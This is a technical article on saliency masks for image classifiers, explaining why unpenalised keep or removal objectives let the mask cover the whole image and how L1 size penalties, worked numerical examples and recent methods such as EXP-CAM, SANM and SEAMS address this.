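# Keeping saliency masks small and faithful: size penalties and random replacement images

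## What a saliency mask is and why it tends to cover the whole image

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field, the list has 1,000 labels and the probabilities add up to 1. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) writes f(x, a) for the probability that the classifier f gives to label a on image x. For example, if f(x, "seal") is 0.95, the classifier gives "seal" a probability of 95%. The network computes this probability using millions of weights, and reading them does not show which part of the photograph mattered.

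A saliency map is one attempt to explain a classifier's output. It gives each pixel a score, meant to show how much that pixel mattered to the output, and people usually view it as a heat map over the picture. People want these maps because a classifier can be highly accurate while relying on a bad rule. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures, so a classifier could get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) reports a real case in which the map for "chocolate sauce" highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Altering the picture by hand showed that the spoon did matter more than the jar, probably because the ImageNet pictures of chocolate sauce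 contain more spoons than jars.

### Masks and composites

A mask is a saliency map with values from 0 to 1 that acts on the picture itself. A value of 1 keeps a pixel and a value of 0 removes it. A classifier needs a complete picture as input, though, so something has to fill the gaps. The usual recipe is a composite:

composite = M·x + (1 − M)·r

Here x is the image, M is the mask, r is the replacement image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The composite shows the original pixel where M is 1, the pixel of r where M is 0, and a blend of 30% original and 70% replacement where M is 0.3. The replacement may be plain grey, a blurred copy of x, random noise or another photograph. The choice matters because the replacement can introduce new evidence for a class. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a patch of constant green may be mistaken for grass and raise the probability of "giraffe".

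The advantage of a mask over an ordinary heat map is that anyone can test it by building the composite, running the classifier on it and reading the probability.

Masks use values between 0 and 1 mainly to make the search possible. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 50,176 ways to keep some and remove the rest, which is too many to try. With continuous values, a computer can calculate how a small change in each mask value would affect the score, adjust all the values slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeat. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 such steps for each image. Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking network that outputs a mask in a single pass and handles more than a hundred images a second.

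### Keeping and removing

Dabkowski and Gal define two regions that a search could look for. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that by itself allows a confident classification. The corresponding keep objective is to find a mask whose kept pixels alone preserve the model's output. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. The corresponding removal objective is to find a mask whose pixels, once removed, destroy the model's output. Fong and Vedaldi proposed much the same pair in the same year, under the names "preservation game" and "deletion game".

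The two regions can differ greatly in size on the same picture. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the sufficient region is tiny, containing only a bit of one seal's face and whiskers. A person would have trouble recognising the animal, yet the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture.

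The same thing happens with current networks. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimised keep masks with a size penalty for pictures of strawberries in a basket, rows of monitors and clusters of apples. The masks covered only one or a few of the objects. Such a mask isn't a complete list of what contributed to the output, and the uncovered strawberries may well have been enough to produce it by themselves.

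Sufficient regions can also be the larger ones. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally gave sparser explanations than the preservation game, since it takes fewer pixels to break the evidence for a class than to maintain it. Redundancy is a likely reason the results differ. Spoiling a few details may be enough to prevent recognition of a single dog, but in an image of five seals, spoiling one still leaves four to be recognized.

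### Why the keep objective alone fails

To run the search, one has to turn the keep objective into a number to minimise. Gupta and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability,

loss = −log f(M·x + (1 − M)·r, a)

averaged over many choices of r. The loss is 0 when the classifier gives label a a probability of 1 on the composite, and it grows as that probability falls. Gupta and colleagues add a further term for the size of the mask. Without that term, the following happens.

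If every value of M is 1, the factor (1 − M) is 0 everywhere, so the result is the original picture x, whatever the replacement image. The loss of this all-ones mask is therefore −log f(x, a), the classifier's loss on the unmasked picture. If the classifier is confident, with f(x, a) = 0.99, that loss is 0.010 using natural logarithms. Because no probability exceeds 1, the loss can't go below 0, so a smaller mask can improve on the all-ones mask by at most 0.010.

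A smaller mask can easily have a higher loss. For example, a mask that keeps a twentieth of the pixels and still yields a probability of 0.90 is informative to a person, but its loss is 0.105, about ten times that of the untouched photograph. The loss therefore favors keeping the whole image, which explains nothing. Dabkowski and Gal defined the *smallest* sufficient region, but this loss only measures whether a region is sufficient and doesn't account for its size.

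Changing the replacement image r does not change the argument, because r has no effect when the mask is all ones. A more distracting replacement may even push the mask to cover more of the image. If r is a random photograph with its own objects, every removed pixel introduces some competing evidence, and only keeping every pixel is sure to exclude it.

The argument does depend on the classifier's confidence. The most that any smaller mask can gain is the whole of the loss on the original image:

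| Probability of the label on the whole image | Loss of the all-ones mask, and the most a smaller mask can gain |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.26 | 1.347 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 |

When a classifier is unsure, removing a distracting background can raise the probability it gives to the correct label. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) report a picture of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, for which a ResNet-18 network gave the correct label a probability of only 0.26. A mask that kept about 5% of the pixels raised this to 0.53, lowering the loss from 1.35 to 0.63. On a picture of Granny Smith apples, masking raised another network's probability from 0.10 to 0.62. In such cases the whole image is not the best mask even by the keep loss alone. However, Suhail and colleagues found these masks with an explicit penalty on area, so the examples show that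 better small masks exist, but not that the keep loss alone would have led to them.

This exception does not apply to some versions of the keep objective, such as the losses used by Suhail and colleagues. These require the masked picture to reproduce the classifier's original output or internal activations as closely as possible, rather than to give one label a high probability. A mask that keeps the whole image has zero mismatch, the lowest possible value, whether or not the classifier was confident.

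### The mirror case

The removal objective fails in the same way. Here M marks the pixels to remove, so the classifier runs on (1 − M)·x + M·r, and the aim is a low probability for label a. An all-ones mask leaves only r. If r is a grey rectangle, the probability of "seal" is presumably close to zero, say 0.001, and a smaller mask could lower it by at most another 0.001. (Fong and Vedaldi use 0 for a deleted pixel, so in their formulas the same failure appears as a mask of zeros.) Using a blurred copy of x as r is a partial exception, because blurring preserves much of the evidence in pictures with little fine detail, such as seashores and mountains.

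Combining the two objectives, as Dabkowski and Gal do, does not by itself prevent the mask from covering the whole image. With an all-ones mask, the kept part is the full picture, which the classifier labels confidently, and the remainder after removal is pure fill, which it does not, so both objectives are close to their best possible values. Dabkowski and Gal's formula therefore also penalizes the average value of the mask, and other methods add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the mask's values. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) also warn in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* that without such terms a masking network may learn to keep the entire image or to remove it, depending on the objective.

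### A direct test

The argument so far concerns which mask has the lowest loss. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, provide a test of whether training actually reaches that mask. Their method, SANM, trains two networks together. One generates a mask for each picture, and the other, a ResNet-18 classifier, labels the picture both whole and masked. SANM fills the removed areas with noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the picture.

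Training minimises the sum of five losses with equal weights. Two are classification losses, one for the whole picture and one for the masked picture. A consistency loss keeps the classifier's internal representation of the masked picture close to that of the whole one. A smoothness loss discourages jumps between neighbouring mask values, and a sparsity loss pushes the mask's values towards a chosen mix of near-0 and near-1. Formby and colleagues included the sparsity loss because they expected that, under classification loss alone, the masks would keep the whole picture. They then removed losses in turn on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes.

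| Losses in training | Accuracy, whole picture (%) | Accuracy, masked picture (%) | Insertion AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |
| Without smoothness | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| Without sparsity | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.35 |
| Classification losses only | 75.00 | 75.03 | 27.81 |

The insertion test reveals pixels from most to least important according to the mask and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A higher area under the resulting curve (insertion AUC) is better.

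Without the sparsity loss, the masks were almost uniformly white, as expected. The network's accuracy was 74.92% on both whole and masked images, which is consistent with the masks changing the images very little. With all five losses, masked accuracy was 7.73 points lower, at 67.19%, but the insertion score was more than twice as high. The insertion test reveals pixels in the order the mask ranks them, and a nearly uniform mask provides little useful order.

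Anyone who chose among these masks by accuracy on the masked picture would therefore choose the white ones. That accuracy measures how much usable information gets through the mask, and a white mask blocks nothing. But a white mask is an empty explanation, because it shows only that the whole picture is sufficient for the classifier, which was known before anyone computed a mask.

The run without the sparsity loss still used the smoothness and consistency losses, but they did not prevent the collapse. A fully white mask brings both losses to zero, because neighbouring mask values are equal and the unchanged image keeps the same internal representation. Removing the smoothness loss instead left the insertion score at 58.88, which suggests that the collapse comes from removing the sparsity loss specifically, not from removing any one of the losses.

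Unlike most methods of this family, SANM trains its classifier alongside the masks. Suhail and colleagues used fixed classifiers and saw the same tendency. When they used only the losses that match the classifier's activations, the explanation grew to cover nearly the entire input image. When they left out just the area cost, the mask stopped at the outline of the object and resembled a segmentation. They show only a handful of example pictures and give no counts, but the examples do show that the mask doesn't always grow to the edges of the image. Many of their pictures had low probabilities to begin with, so removing some background may have lowered the remaining losses even without an area cost.

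### Two other faults of saliency maps

One old complaint about saliency maps is that they are noisy. The simplest kind of map uses the gradient of the class score, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Such maps tend to show bright specks in regions with nothing of interest. Fong and Vedaldi attribute part of the problem to the gradient itself. For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so the map carries no information about the particular image being explained. Neural networks have a milder form of the same problem.

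Researchers still have not settled what causes the noise in plain gradient maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes these maps as noisy and visually cluttered, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a weakness of the method. The usual remedy is to average the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of the image. None of this applies to the white mask, which has no noise. The gradient also measures sensitivity to small changes, which a keep mask does not. In a comparison by Trędowicz and colleagues, a sensitivity-based map of a basket of strawberries highlighted all the visible fruit, while their keep mask needed only part of it.

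Another fault is that a map may not depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and computed the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backprop passed on pictures with several objects. Maps should still depend on the model, and recent methods can still fall short of this requirement. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with those computed after the network's last three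 layers received random weights.

A white mask depends on the classifier, even though two quite different classifiers would get the same one if both are confident. The search for a keep mask runs the classifier at every step, and it returns the whole image because the whole image preserves the output. A penalty on mask size makes this dependence visible. Trędowicz and colleagues, whose loss includes such a penalty, repeated their search on 100 ImageNet pictures after giving every parameter of the network a random value. The regions selected by the old and new masks had an average overlap of 0.042, where 1 means identical regions.

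## The case for an L1 penalty on mask size

The simplest way to keep a mask from covering the whole image is to put a price on every pixel it keeps. An L1 penalty adds up the mask's values and multiplies the sum by a constant, λ (lambda):

objective(M) = loss(M) + λ·sum(M)

The loss can be any of the keep losses in the previous section. The L1 penalty is named after the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers. Mask values are never negative, so their L1 norm is just their sum.

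A very small L1 penalty is enough to reverse the earlier result, in which the all-ones mask had a loss of 0.010 and a mask with a twentieth of the pixels had a loss of 0.105. On a 224 by 224 image, the small mask's loss is 0.095 higher but it uses about 47,667 fewer pixels, so its loss plus penalty is lower for any λ above about 0.000002.

### The keep rule

The penalty also implies a rule for each pixel. Suppose the search raises one mask value by a tiny amount δ. The penalty rises by λδ. Let g be the rate at which keeping more of that pixel lowers the loss, so the loss falls by gδ. The objective then changes by (λ − g)δ, which leaves three cases:

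- If g is greater than λ, raising the value improves the objective, and the value climbs until it reaches 1.
- If g is less than λ, lowering the value improves the objective, and the value falls until it reaches 0.
- A value can settle between 0 and 1 only where g equals λ.

So λ is an exchange rate: it is the amount of loss that one fully kept pixel has to save to earn its place.

A pixel's rate g depends on what else the mask keeps. In a picture of five seals, the pixels in one seal's face may have a high g while the other seals are hidden, but a g near zero once another face is visible. So more than one mask can satisfy the rule on the same picture, and which one a search finds depends partly on where it starts.

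The rule is why the usual penalty is the plain sum of mask values rather than, for example, the sum of their squares. The slope of a squared penalty, 2λM, shrinks to zero as M does, so a pixel with even a little useful evidence keeps a small positive value. The slope of the L1 penalty is λ at every positive M, so pixels with weak evidence go to exactly 0.

### A worked example with four patches

Consider an image with only four patches, which carry evidence 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the label. The classifier's probability is

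p = sigmoid(−3 + kept evidence)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. With nothing kept, p is 0.047. With everything kept, it is 0.982. If each patch is either kept or removed, there are sixteen possible masks, but for any given number of patches the best choice is always the strongest ones. That leaves five candidates. The last four columns give the loss plus λ times the number of patches kept.

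| Patches kept | p | Loss | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 3.049 | 3.049 | 3.049 | 3.049 | 3.049 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.323 | 0.413 | 0.613 | 4.313 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.249 | 0.649 | 8.049 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.318 | 0.918 | 12.018 |
| All four | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.418 | 1.218 | 16.018 |

At λ = 0.01, the mask with the lowest total keeps patches 1 to 3. Patch 4 carries no evidence, so any positive λ removes it. At λ = 0.1 the best mask keeps patches 1 and 2, and at λ = 0.3 it keeps only patch 1. At λ = 4 the best mask is empty, because keeping patch 1 lowers the loss by 2.735 but adds a penalty of 4.

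In practice, mask values are fractional. For this classifier, the rate g is the patch's evidence multiplied by (1 − p). With λ = 0.3 and only patch 1 kept, 1 − p is 0.269, so patch 2 has a rate of 0.538. This is well above λ, so patch 2's value rises, which raises p and lowers the rate until 2·(1 − p) = 0.3. At that point, p = 0.85 and patch 2 has a value of about 0.37. Patch 1 stays at 1 because its rate of 0.6 is above λ, and patch 3 stays at 0 because its rate of 0.15 is below λ. The total is 0.573, lower than the 0.613 of the best all-or-nothing mask.

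At a value of 0.37, patch 2 appears in the composite as a faint blend with the fill. This dimming makes the mask harder to read, because a person can't easily tell whether the classifier needed patch 2. The L1 penalty dims only one patch in this example, while a squared penalty at the same λ would dim three, with values of about 0.92, 0.46 and 0.23.

### Setting λ

Some methods penalise the sum of the mask's values and others the average. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of values in the mask, so on a 224 by 224 mask, a weight of 1 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.00002 on the sum. The effect of a weight on the sum also depends on resolution. Doubling a mask's height and width quadruples the number of values, so the penalty for covering the same part of the picture also quadruples unless the weight λ is reduced.

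Fong and Vedaldi made the adjustment by hand in a 2017 experiment, reported in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*. They placed masks on the internal layers of the network VGG-16 instead of on the image. The layers get smaller towards the output, and the smaller masks needed a larger λ. The last column multiplies their λ by the number of values in the mask, which gives the penalty for a full mask.

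| Mask size | λ on the sum | Cost of a full mask |
|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 0.00005 | 0.63 |
| 56 × 56 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 13 × 13 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The λ values vary by a factor of 200, but the penalty for a full mask varies by a factor of about 11, so much of the apparent variation in λ comes from differences in units. The full-mask penalty also stays below 1, the most that a probability can fall.

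If λ is too low, the mask keeps pixels that contribute almost nothing, and at zero nothing stops it from covering the whole image. Raising λ too far removes evidence the classification depends on, and past some point the mask is empty. Between these extremes, λ controls how much of the object appears. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), heavy weights on area and smoothness gave a very small region of a dog. Relaxing them brought in more of the dog and some background, and relaxing the area weight further brought in the whole dog.

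An L1 penalty with a fixed weight λ lets the mask's size vary with the image, which is useful because a classifier may need 2% of one image and 20% of another. However, no value of λ is the correct one, and the same λ can produce masks of very different sizes on different images, so some researchers set the size directly instead.

### Two methods from 2017

The penalty entered this field through two papers written in parallel. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a separate mask for every image. Their preservation game, the keep objective, minimises

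λ·sum(m) − f(composite)

where f is the probability of the chosen class. Their deletion game, on which they mostly relied, minimises

λ·sum(1 − m) + f(composite)

Here 1 − m is the removed part, so the penalty falls on removal.

The L1 penalty alone did not give usable masks. One mask, meant to suppress the classes predicted for a picture of a cup, added structured swirls along the rim. In another picture, the mask put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it was supposed to delete in place. Both masks lowered the score by exploiting quirks of the network. The L1 term measures how much a mask removes, regardless of shape, so a thin, intricate pattern gets the same penalty as a compact patch with the same total.

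Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a TV penalty, and they jittered the picture by a few pixels during the search so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment. They also optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarged it by a factor of eight. By default, the L1 weight λ was 0.0001 and the TV weight was 0.01. Removing one 8 by 8 pixel cell thus had to lower the class probability by more than 0.0001 to be worthwhile, and removing the entire picture added an L1 penalty of only 0.078. If the class starts at a probability of 0.9, removing everything still scores far better than leaving the picture alone, so in practice the L1 penalty affects which mask is selected from those that destroy the class.

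Fong and Vedaldi also compared starting points for the mask. Random masks and masks filled with 0, 0.5 or 1 did worse than a centred circle with the smallest radius that suppressed the class score by at least 99%. Starting from this circle, the search could trim a mask that already worked. Fong and Vedaldi also thought the deletion masks looked better than the preservation masks. They reasoned that there is always some evidence to delete, whereas in a difficult picture with a low score, it may be hard to strengthen the evidence without introducing artefacts.

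Dabkowski and Gal objected that optimising each mask separately is slow and fits the mask too closely to one image. They trained their masking network on many pictures instead. Its objective has four terms:

L(M) = λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f(kept part) + λ₃·f(remainder)^λ₄

TV(M) is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. AV(M) is the average mask value, so it is an L1 penalty divided by the number of pixels. The third term is the keep objective, and the fourth is the removal objective, computed on the image with the masked region removed. For ImageNet, the weights were λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

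The exponent of 0.3 makes the removal term steep near zero. Lowering the remainder's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the term from 1.26 to 0.63. Without the exponent, the same step would reduce it by only 0.045. This steepness strongly favors masks that hide the last traces of an object, which tends to make the mask larger.

By comparison, the area term looks very weak. The average mask value can't exceed 1, so shrinking a mask from the whole image to nothing lowers the loss by at most 0.001. For a label at 99% confidence, a drop in probability to 98.9% raises the loss by slightly more than that. Taken literally, the formula would still favour a mask close to the whole image for a confident classifier. (If the same weight applied to a sum over all 50,176 pixels, a full mask would add about 50 to the loss, so the choice between average and sum matters a great deal.) Yet the published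 masks fit tightly around objects.

The training procedure probably explains part of the difference. The masking network receives a picture and a class, and should mark only objects of that class. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the true class, the network learned to ignore this input and masked the dominant object every time. So in 30% of cases they supplied a false class and applied only the area term. The network can lower the loss in these cases only by outputting an empty mask, and it can't distinguish these cases from the others without using the class it was given.

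The area term may have more effect through false labels than its weight on true labels suggests, because of how the network is designed. The first stage takes features from a frozen ResNet-50, an image classifier, and weakens them at every location that doesn't match a learned description of the requested class. Training on false labels teaches this filter to shut off locations with no sign of the class, and the same filter presumably shuts off background when the label is true.

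Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking network for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet pictures. The masks for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the three, were slightly larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that a weaker classifier needs more evidence. The keep rule leads to the same prediction, because if the probability is still rising after the first patches are in place, the gain from further patches continues to outweigh the size penalty.

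### Applying the penalty only after success

In the four-patch example, a λ of 4 emptied the mask. Phang and colleagues largely avoid this with a rule from Zolna and colleagues, which penalizes the mask's size only when the mask meets its goal. For the keep objective, they apply the L1 term only when the classifier labels the kept part correctly, and for the removal objective, only when it gets the remainder wrong.

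Suppose a probability above 0.5 counts as correct in the example. The search starts from an empty mask, where there is no penalty, so it raises the value of patch 1. At a value of 0.75, the kept evidence is 3 and p reaches 0.5. The penalty then switches on, pushes the value back down and switches off again, so the value of patch 1 hovers around 0.75. A penalty weight that is too high now gives a barely sufficient mask, which is a milder failure than an empty one.

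Under this rule, if the classifier mislabels the whole picture and no smaller part of it does better, the keep-side penalty never applies, so nothing on that side shrinks the mask.

When Phang and colleagues used both objectives, they gave each its own L1 weight and found that tuning the two separately helped a great deal. For a fixed classifier, the best weights in their search were 1 for the keep objective and 10 for the removal objective, with a TV weight of 0.001. They write the penalty as a sum over pixels, but weights of this size only make sense for an average, because no single pixel could lower the loss by 10.

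The choice of objective also affected mask size. With a fixed classifier and the keep objective alone, the average mask value was 11.2%. Adding a removal objective, which aims to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rest of the image, raised it to 35.5%. λ differed between the two results because each used the best settings found for its objective, but the increase is consistent with the photograph of seals in the previous section.

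### EXP-CAM and other recent methods

The L1 penalty is still in use, usually as one term among several. EXP-CAM, by Suhail and colleagues, and the earlier activation-matching paper by the same three researchers train a small network from scratch for every image, which takes seconds. The explanation is e = M·x, the picture with the removed pixels set to 0. EXP-CAM's objective is a weighted sum of seven terms:

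| Term | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | weighted sum over layers of the distance between activations on x and on e | Different internal activity in the classifier |
| Cross-entropy | −log p(y) on e | A lower probability for y, the original predicted label |
| KL divergence | KL(probabilities on x, probabilities on e) | A change in the probability of any class |
| Area | sum of M | Every kept pixel |
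| Binarisation | sum of \|M − M²\| | Values between 0 and 1 |
| Total variation | sum of absolute differences between neighbours | Speckles and ragged edges |
| Robustness | −log p(y) on M·x + (1 − M)·r, with r random noise | A label that changes when noise fills the removed area |

Only the area term penalizes a mask that keeps all of a confidently classified image. But on its own it often produced scattered speckles, so Suhail and colleagues pair it with total variation (TV) to get connected regions.

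The masks can be very small. The mask for a single otter kept about 2% of the pixels, mostly the face and some fur, and the classifier still gave the right label with high confidence. On handwritten digits, masks that kept 1–2% of the pixels preserved a small network's label and confidence.

Small masks also made some errors easier to understand. When a ResNet-18 network misclassified a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, Suhail and colleagues found that the mask fell almost entirely on a decorative print on the seat. A mask of the whole seat would have been less useful because it would not have singled out the print. In another picture, the mask for a dog included its leash, which the researchers attribute to the many leashed dogs in the training data.

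The weights behind these results vary from image to image. Suhail and colleagues list them for several images, five of which appear below. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which mask is best, so the ratio in the fourth column is a better guide to how heavily each pixel is penalized than the area weight itself.

| Image and network | Area weight | Cross-entropy weight | Ratio | Probability, whole → masked |
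|---|---|---|---|---|
| House finch, EfficientNet | 15 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.11 → not given |
| Zucchini, EfficientNet | 45 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.59 → 0.89 |
| Granny Smith, ConvNeXt | 24 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.10 → 0.62 |
| Jackfruit, MobileNet | 5.3 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.62 → 0.92 |
| Window shade, EfficientNet | 80 | 25 | 3.2 | 0.22 → 0.78 |

The area weight varies by a factor of 15, and the ratio by a factor of about 3.5. Suhail and colleagues present the freedom to choose these values as an advantage, because a user can ask for a tighter or looser explanation, but it also makes masks hard to compare. If a jackfruit mask is larger than a zucchini mask, the classifier may have needed more of the jackfruit, or the penalty per pixel may just have been lower.

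SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, uses one price throughout. It places the price on a budget, α, which the search adjusts together with the mask. Each pixel has a positive score u, and the mask is

M = clip(α·u / mean(u), 0, 1)

where clip cuts off anything above 1. The average mask value therefore can't exceed α. The objective is the squared error between the model's output on the composite and its output on the original picture, plus 2.0·α. When the output is a single probability, the squared error can't exceed 1, so a budget above 0.5 can never be worth its cost.

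In practice the budgets were far smaller. Over ten pictures and four networks, the average budget was 1.0–1.7% when the mask had to preserve a class probability, and 2.0–11.3% when it had to preserve the network's overall summary of the picture, a list of several hundred numbers. Because the penalty weight was 2.0 in every case, these differences come from the networks and from what the mask had to preserve.

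λ alone doesn't determine mask size. Trędowicz and colleagues note that longer runs give sparser masks, so two masks with the same λ can differ in size because one search stopped after 50 steps and the other after 500.

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) extended the penalty from classifiers to vision-language models. These models take a picture and a question and write an answer, so there is no single class probability to preserve. Instead, they built a score from the answer's tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. Many tokens hardly depend on the picture. For example, once the model has written the start of "Leonardo da Vinci", it can complete the name without the picture. So they compared each token's probability given the real picture with its probability given a fully blurred one, and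 kept only the tokens whose probability fell sharply under blur. The score f is the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities.

Writing R for the marked region, their objective is

f(picture with R blurred) − f(blurred picture with R restored) + 1·‖R‖₁ + 0.1·e^(−γt)·‖R‖₂ + 10·BTV(R)

The first two terms are the removal and keep objectives. ‖R‖₁ is the L1 penalty, and BTV is a variant of the TV penalty. ‖R‖₂ is an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared values. It is meant to stabilize the early part of the search, and its weight decreases as the step count t grows.

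For a given sum, an L2 norm is lowest when all the values are equal, so the L2 term favours a faint mask over a selective one, as the four-patch example suggests. On MMVP, a set of 300 visual questions, adding the term at a weight of 0.1 raised the insertion score for the model LLaVA-1.5 from 0.794 to 0.811, but at a weight of 1.0 the score fell to 0.705. Xing and colleagues say only that too large a term disturbs the objective, but a bias towards spread-out masks would produce the same pattern.

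Xing and colleagues' masks beat the rival methods on insertion and deletion for all three models they compared, though on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5 the margin was narrow, 0.811 against 0.805 for the best rival. Some advantage was to be expected, because the objective optimises nearly the same quantities that those tests measure. If blurring the picture barely changes the answer, there is nothing for the search to find. They filtered such questions out of three benchmarks, which left 34–47% of each.

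### The dimming objection

Formby and colleagues raise the main objection to the L1 penalty: a mask can often satisfy it by dimming the whole picture evenly, without selecting any region. A mask with a value of 0.4 everywhere has the same sum as one that keeps 40% of the pixels and removes the rest.

The arithmetic is right, and a small change to the four-patch example shows when it matters. If patch 2 carries evidence 4, the same as patch 1, and λ stays at 0.3, only the sum of the two patches' mask values affects the objective, and the best sum is about 1.38. Values of 1 and 0.38 are then as good as 0.69 and 0.69. Where evidence is spread evenly and the classifier adds it up, the L1 penalty doesn't favour a selective mask over a dim one.

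Other terms can then favour dimming. Dabkowski and Gal use squared differences for TV, as do Phang and colleagues. With squared differences, a single step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two steps of 0.5 add 0.5 in total, so the penalty is lower for soft edges and partial values. EXP-CAM uses absolute differences, which don't have this bias because the total is 1 in both cases.

Dabkowski and Gal also show a real example in which a faint mask changes a picture of a tabby cat so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. The L1 penalty for such a mask is very small. A removal value of 0.02 at every pixel, for example, gives the same penalty as removing 2% of the picture completely.

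Even so, masks trained with L1 are often selective. Phang and colleagues found that, for most of their models, mask values on held-out pictures clustered near 0 and near 1. These models combined an L1 penalty with squared TV, the combination that should be vulnerable to dimming. Forcing the masks to be binary raised the localisation error (the share of pictures in which a box drawn around the mask misses the labelled object) from 39.4% to 42.9% with a fixed classifier and from 33.6% to 38.1% with classifiers trained alongside the masks. If dimming had been spoiling the original masks, the binary constraint should have lowered the error.

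SEAMS provides a second piece of evidence, because its search begins with the mask that Formby and colleagues warn about. All pixels start with equal scores and the budget starts at 0.25, so every mask value is 0.25. By the end, according to Trędowicz and colleagues, the masks are close to two-valued, with only a narrow band of intermediate values. They credit the division by mean(u), because raising one pixel's score lowers the share of all the others. A plain L1 penalty doesn't include this division, so the result supports a method closely related to L1 more than it supports L1 itself.

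A likely reason for both results is that real classifiers don't just add up evidence. In the example, each further bit of a patch adds less than the one before, which is why a partial mask value can be best. But if a feature such as an eye is useless until it is fairly clear, half-revealing it incurs half the penalty and brings much less than half the benefit, so it is better to keep the eye fully or drop it.

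Where dimming does occur, EXP-CAM's binarisation term is a direct remedy. The term is M − M² for each mask value M, which is 0 at M = 0 and M = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at M = 0.5. In the original four-patch example, giving this term a weight of 0.3 raises the total for the mask with patch 2 at 0.37 from 0.573 to 0.643. The total for patch 1 alone stays at 0.613, which is now lower, so patch 2 returns to 0. EXP-CAM also passes its masks through a hard threshold during training, so its crisp masks show that the term is easy to add but are little evidence of what L1 would have done by itself.

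Formby and colleagues chose a different remedy for SANM. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to each mask's values and penalise the fitted curve's distance from a target curve with most of its weight near 0 and 1. An evenly dimmed mask is far from that target. But their ablation compares this penalty only with no sparsity penalty, not with an L1 term, so it doesn't show that L1 would have dimmed the masks.

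Their remedy has a weakness that L1 avoids. The target curve requires a certain share of mask values to be near 0, and in many medical scans the black background supplies that share. In ultrasound pictures of the abdomen and pelvis, Formby and colleagues found that masks could meet the target this way while keeping much of the central scan. With an L1 penalty, removing a black border doesn't reduce the penalty for keeping the pixels inside it.

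## The case for setting the mask's size directly

A limit on a mask's size is easier to understand and check than a penalty weight. A user can ask for the best mask that covers 10% of the picture, but has no obvious reason to prefer an L1 weight λ of 0.0001 to one of 0.0002 before seeing the masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) makes this argument against Fong and Vedaldi's own 2017 method. That method's objective combines the classifier's score, the mask's area and the mask's smoothness, which are "not commensurate", so there is no clear basis for comparing masks made with different weights. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same argument about deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", while a limit on size is in the same units as the size itself.

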